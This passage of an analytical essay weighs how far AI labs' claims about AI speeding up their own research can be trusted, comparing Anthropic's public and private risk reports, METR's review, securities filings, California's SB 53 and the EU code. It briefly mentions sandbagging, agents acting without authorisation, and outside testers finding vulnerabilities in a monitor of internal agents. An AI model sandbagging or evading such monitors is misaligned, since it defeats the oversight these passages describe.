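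### Two versions of the August risk report

On the same day, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had read both the private and public versions, and the two differed on whether the company had reached its threshold.

Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its work significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in private. Its central estimate was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that describing the result as roughly 2 would have been more informative than describing it as less than 2.

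METR's criticism is fair. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but that estimate was just under 2 and very uncertain, so there was a substantial chance that the true figure was over 2. Readers of the public version couldn't have known that, and might reasonably have imagined 1.3. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had told the public it was seeing signs of acceleration, so it hadn't hidden the direction of the trend, but it didn't disclose how close it might be to its own limit.

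METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low for the models covered, those of July 15, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. These views are compatible because Anthropic treats a doubling as a "potential early warning", not as the danger itself. The company worries most about self-reinforcing progress, which it imagines as a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in effective scale within a year. Even so, the assessed risk had risen since the spring, when METR (2026) accepted a rating of "very low" for Opus 4.6.

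The review also came late. The public learned that the July models might have crossed the threshold nearly four months after July 15. At 29 points a year, Anthropic's models would have gained about nine points on the index in that time, which used to take them seven months. In September, Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still described the pace of progress as in line with the trend.

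### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

Anthropic's position changed within about a week in November. At the start of the month, it told prospective investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR's two documents came out on November 5. The next day, Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. On November 9, the system card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 still treated the threshold as unmet.

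In the amended filing of November 10, Anthropic based its declaration that the threshold had been met on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". So it did not accept that its existing models had doubled the pace, and it made no concession about the models it had in July.

METR's figures are consistent with both Cotra's reading and Anthropic's. METR's central estimate is that progress is about twice as fast as before. That meets the policy's first condition unless the baseline period was unusually slow, which METR lists as a possible error. The policy also requires progress to be twice as fast as it would be without AI, and METR's central estimates imply that it is only about 1.7 times as fast. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, overall progress would have to be about 2.7 times the old rate to meet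 this second condition. METR would not have been surprised by a figure that high, but it isn't what most of the team believed.

Anthropic could therefore have kept arguing that it had not observed a doubling. The word "expect" in the policy made that argument unnecessary, because a company that is near the threshold and still accelerating can expect to pass it however it reads the current data. So the declaration is good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its next models, but weaker evidence of how much its current ones contribute.

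The declaration also has practical consequences, because Anthropic's August risk report listed safeguards that the company planned to complete by the time its models reached the threshold. They included ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for problems, and systematic alignment assessments. Anthropic also planned to have internal testers who could find more ways around its safeguards than everyone in its public bug bounty programme combined. Mowshowitz read the plans in August and thought that Anthropic was not close to having all of this in place, and that it would not be enough even if it were.

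### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

No outside group seems to have published a comparable assessment of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. METR's home page features only one acceleration assessment, which is of Anthropic. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but it examined the risk of agents operating without authorisation inside those companies, not how much those agents speed up research.

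METR's result doesn't necessarily apply to the other companies, which have different models and different amounts of computing power per researcher. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. The estimate of 1.4 that includes all developers' models is no substitute, because it comes from benchmark scores without the interviews and internal records that METR used to judge the cause.

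OpenAI has published some figures about research acceleration. dprkay reads one of its graphs as showing that the researcher at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of AI a day by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. That is heavy use, even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of the listed price, as dprkay supposes it might be. But the figure measures what the company puts into research, not how fast its models improve. OpenAI has also given outsiders access for a different purpose, letting METR and Redwood Research spend three weeks testing the system that monitors its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in it.

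## Incentives and legal liability behind each account

There is little outside evidence on how much AI speeds up research, so readers depend mostly on what the companies say about themselves. The credibility of a company's claims depends partly on what it gains if readers believe them.

Claiming that agents make staff several times as productive helps a company sell those agents and raise money from investors who hope AI will speed up its own development. Finding that the same model is below an autonomy threshold spares the company extra safeguards, delay and scrutiny. Both incentives can influence what the company publishes without anyone lying, because the staff who write an announcement choose the most impressive true number, and the staff who write a system card decide how much a borderline test result matters.

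A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight because the speaker has little reason to make it if it is false. For this reason, Amodei's estimate that AI had sped up progress by 15% to 20% is more informative than his 90% remark. But he gave the estimate while explaining why Anthropic had not pulled ahead of its competitors, and a small number suited that explanation.

| Document | Main audience | What the company could gain from an error | Checks | Legal penalty for a false statement |
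|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | Customers, investors, possible recruits | Sales and funding, if it overstates productivity | Almost none before the words are out | Securities fraud, if the speaker knowingly or recklessly misled investors |
| Blog post | The same, plus other researchers | The same | Colleagues and company lawyers | The same |
| System card | Customers, safety researchers, regulators | Fewer safeguards and less delay, if it understates ability | Many contributors, some short outside tests | Up to $1 million per violation in California |
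| Risk report | Safety researchers, regulators, the company's own staff | The same, plus less scrutiny | Staff who read the full text, sometimes an outside reviewer | The same |
| Securities filing | Investors | A higher share price, if it overstates productivity | Lawyers, auditors, underwriters, questions from the regulator | Investors' losses, even if the error was innocent |

The penalties overlap more than the table shows. Securities fraud law can apply to a system card that misleads investors, and the California law can apply to an interview.

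### Sales talk and securities law

US securities law penalises false statements only if they are material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider them important. Courts treat vague praise, which lawyers call puffery, as immaterial. In 2009 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against JPMorgan Chase over statements that its risk management was highly disciplined and that the bank set the standard for integrity. The court found these too general for any reasonable investor to rely on. Courts would probably treat "Welcome to the AGI era" as puffery too.

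The claim "AI writes 90% of our code" is checkable, so it is not puffery. An investor would still find it hard to sue over such a remark in an interview. Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, requires private plaintiffs to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Amodei's quick qualification, "not uniformly", would help his defence. His original prediction would be even harder to attack, because a failed forecast is not fraud if the speaker believed it.

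The rules are much stricter for a registration statement such as Anthropic's. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if any part of it, when it took effect, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or left out a fact needed to keep the rest from misleading. Buyers don't have to show that the company was careless or meant to deceive them. Directors and underwriters are liable too, unless they show they investigated with reasonable care, so they have a personal reason to ask where a number came from. The cover of Anthropic's October filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

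Anthropic (2026) announced that its registration statement took effect on November 18 and that it had priced the shares at $83. Two days later, it closed the sale of 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). Damages under Section 11 depend on how far the shares fall below the price paid, so each dollar per share lost because of a false statement could lead to up to $1.1 billion in damages.

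This is a good reason to believe the specific numbers in the filing. But a company can also protect itself by leaving its terms vague. For example, Anthropic's claim of a 45-fold rise in code per engineer would be hard to disprove because the company didn't define what counts as a contribution.

Securities law treats opinions differently from statements of fact. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. The statement can still be misleading if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the statement. Anthropic's declaration that it has met its AI research threshold is largely an opinion about the future. The threat of a lawsuit is therefore a reason to think that Anthropic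 believed the declaration and had some basis for it, but it doesn't show that the declaration is correct. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic doesn't say in the filing which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

Zinner also compared three drafts of the paragraph. On October 26 Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. A week later, in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it added that this had already happened. In the November 10 version, Anthropic kept that admission, declared the threshold met, and dropped a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

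One would expect those changes from a company worried about Section 11. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, Alphabet, a federal appeals court ruled that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead investors if it has already come true. New data or questions from the regulator could also have prompted the changes.

CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported OpenAI's filing, but the company does not seem to have published an equivalent prospectus since. Alphabet has been a public company for years, and its chief executive gave the 25% figure for AI-written code on a call with investors in October 2024. Rule 10b-5 covers such calls, so that figure carried somewhat more legal risk than an ordinary interview remark.

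### An enforcement case about autonomy

In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but the commission found that the vast majority of orders still needed human intervention. It ordered Presto to stop violating securities law but imposed no fine, partly because of the company's cooperation and poor finances.

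Presto's system did help take orders, but the company falsely claimed that people didn't. An AI developer would run the same legal risk if it told investors that a model had carried out a research project alone when staff had been correcting it throughout. Saying that AI wrote 90% of the code doesn't claim that the model worked alone, though many readers will take it that way.

### California's ban on false safety statements

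The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) bans developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers (those with over $500 million in annual revenue) also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban applies to any statement, so it covers interviews as well as system cards.

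The first rule doesn't apply well to claims about AI research. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must help with weapons of mass destruction, commit a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evade control. Doubling the pace of AI progress is none of these, though it could make them more likely. A company that exaggerated its staff's productivity would probably break neither rule, though one that misreported whether a model had crossed its research threshold would more plausibly break the second, which covers the company's own framework.

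There is also an exception for statements that were both made "in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so sincerity alone does not excuse a careless claim. Anthropic could probably use the exception for its public statement in August that the acceleration was below a factor of 2, even though its private estimate was only just below 2. METR found it plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking they had not.

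The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. A public finding that it had lied about safety would hurt it far more than the fine.

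Someone has to discover the false statement first. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step for transparency but objects that it has no mechanism for verifying that companies keep their commitments. Employees are the most likely to discover a false statement, and LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that they can now report a large developer that makes materially false statements about its framework. This strengthens the check on Anthropic's risk reports, because the employees who get the full text can compare it with the public version.

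A penalty for false statements could also lead companies to say less. Commenters on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* debated this, and one thought the penalty does more good than harm as long as the law also requires detailed disclosures. The law does this only in part. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. It can redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. It must send its assessments of risk from internal use, which is where AI research happens, to a state emergency office, and these are exempt from public records requests.

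### What the EU asks for

The European Union asks for much more detail but makes less of it public. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets out how companies with the most capable general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. The code is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed it.

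Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. In it, a company must describe the model, justify its view that the risks are acceptable, and identify the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also explain how it ran its tests, include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and attach the reports of independent evaluators or explain why there were none. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk.

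Two of the code's requirements address weaknesses in the published system cards. Companies must use state-of-the-art elicitation and guard against sandbagging. This requirement would have made it harder to report a score from a weak harness without comment. Companies must also estimate when their models will reach higher levels of risk. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the code, has a heading for these estimates. Such an estimate would have made OpenAI's September finding on GPT-6 Astra more informative.

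The European Commission could begin enforcing the rules on August 2, 2026. Under the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more. Giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information is one of the grounds for a fine. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $1.2 billion.

### Precise claims and the conclusions drawn from them

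While checking Amodei's 90% remark for Redwood Research in the autumn of 2025, Greenblatt advised against putting much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even on simple questions, unless something more official and precise backs them up. Amodei had an incentive to imply that his prediction had come true and that AI was progressing quickly. Greenblatt said he does believe "specific, precise, and non-speculative claims" in Anthropic's system cards, because more mechanisms prevent falsehoods there. He wanted the company to publish its share of AI-written code in a similar document and explain what it had counted.

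The figure Anthropic later published supports him. It was measured, came with a definition, and was lower than the one the company's leaders had been quoting.

Even precise claims can be wrong, as with Anthropic's count of 0 of 16 in its Opus 4.6 survey. The error was small, but it favoured the conclusion Anthropic was arguing for, and it took an outside reviewer with access to unpublished material to find it.

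A bigger limitation is that Greenblatt's rule covers only non-speculative claims, and a judgment about whether a model crosses a threshold is speculative. A reader who fully trusts OpenAI's count of the bugs GPT-6 Astra fixed has no more reason to believe that the model was less useful than a mid-career engineer. Similarly, the law makes it more likely that the filing is right that engineers contribute 45 times as much code, but it doesn't help a reader judge how much faster research goes as a result.

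### When an alarming finding pays

So far, a finding that a model is dangerous has counted as a statement against the company's interest. Sceptics reply that such findings can also help the company, because a model that might transform the world sounds worth paying for, and strict regulation can hurt small competitors more than the company that called for it.

Anthropic's filing gives this argument some support. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. An investor who accepts that plan would welcome news that AI is about to double the pace of progress. Alarming statements haven't kept investors away, either. Anthropic raised $65 billion in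 May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, and the next month it floated the idea of a pause in AI development. But R&D World puts its annualised revenue at about $47 billion in late May, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, and growth like that would attract investors with or without warnings.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger in the filing, mentioning existential risk only briefly to sound like a normal company. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the threshold in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, only new wording in a filing amended eight days before the registration statement took effect. Legal caution explains this quiet disclosure better than hype does. Shareholders sue over undisclosed risks but hardly ever over unnecessary warnings, so lawyers have good reason to include a borderline finding.

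That makes the declaration weaker evidence than an ordinary admission against interest, though not for the reason the sceptics give. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6.2 Astra High is somewhat closer to such an admission, because the rating brought extra security duties and OpenAI had no prospectus to protect. Even so, the description "as useful as a mid-career engineer" would appeal to customers.

### The same claim in an interview and in a filing

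Bayes' rule shows how much a speaker's incentives should matter. A reader's belief, expressed as odds, changes like this:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{chance of hearing the claim if it is true}}{\text{chance of hearing the claim if it is false}}$$

Suppose a company claims that AI has at least doubled its researchers' output, and a reader initially thinks there is a one in three chance that it has (odds of 1 to 2). The numbers here are invented.

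| | Interview | Securities filing |
|---|---|---|
| Chance the company makes the claim if it is true | 90% | 60% |
| Chance the company makes the claim if it is false | 60% | 6% |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 10 |
| Reader's belief after hearing the claim | 43% | 83% |

The executive in the interview would probably make the claim whether or not it was true, so hearing it raises the reader's confidence in it only from 33% to 43%. The lawyers would often cut a true claim from the filing because the evidence might not satisfy them, but they would almost always cut a false one, so the claim is much more convincing when it appears in the filing.

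If the executive repeats the claim in ten interviews, the repetition adds little evidence. The reader can't multiply the odds by 1.5 for each interview, because all ten reflect the same person's belief and the same incentive.

Silence, by contrast, is stronger evidence in an interview than in a filing. If the interviewer asks about productivity and the executive doesn't make the claim, the reader's belief in it should fall to 11%, because an executive this keen to boast would probably have made it if it were true. If the claim is missing from the filing, belief should fall only to about 18%, because the lawyers might have removed it even if it were true.
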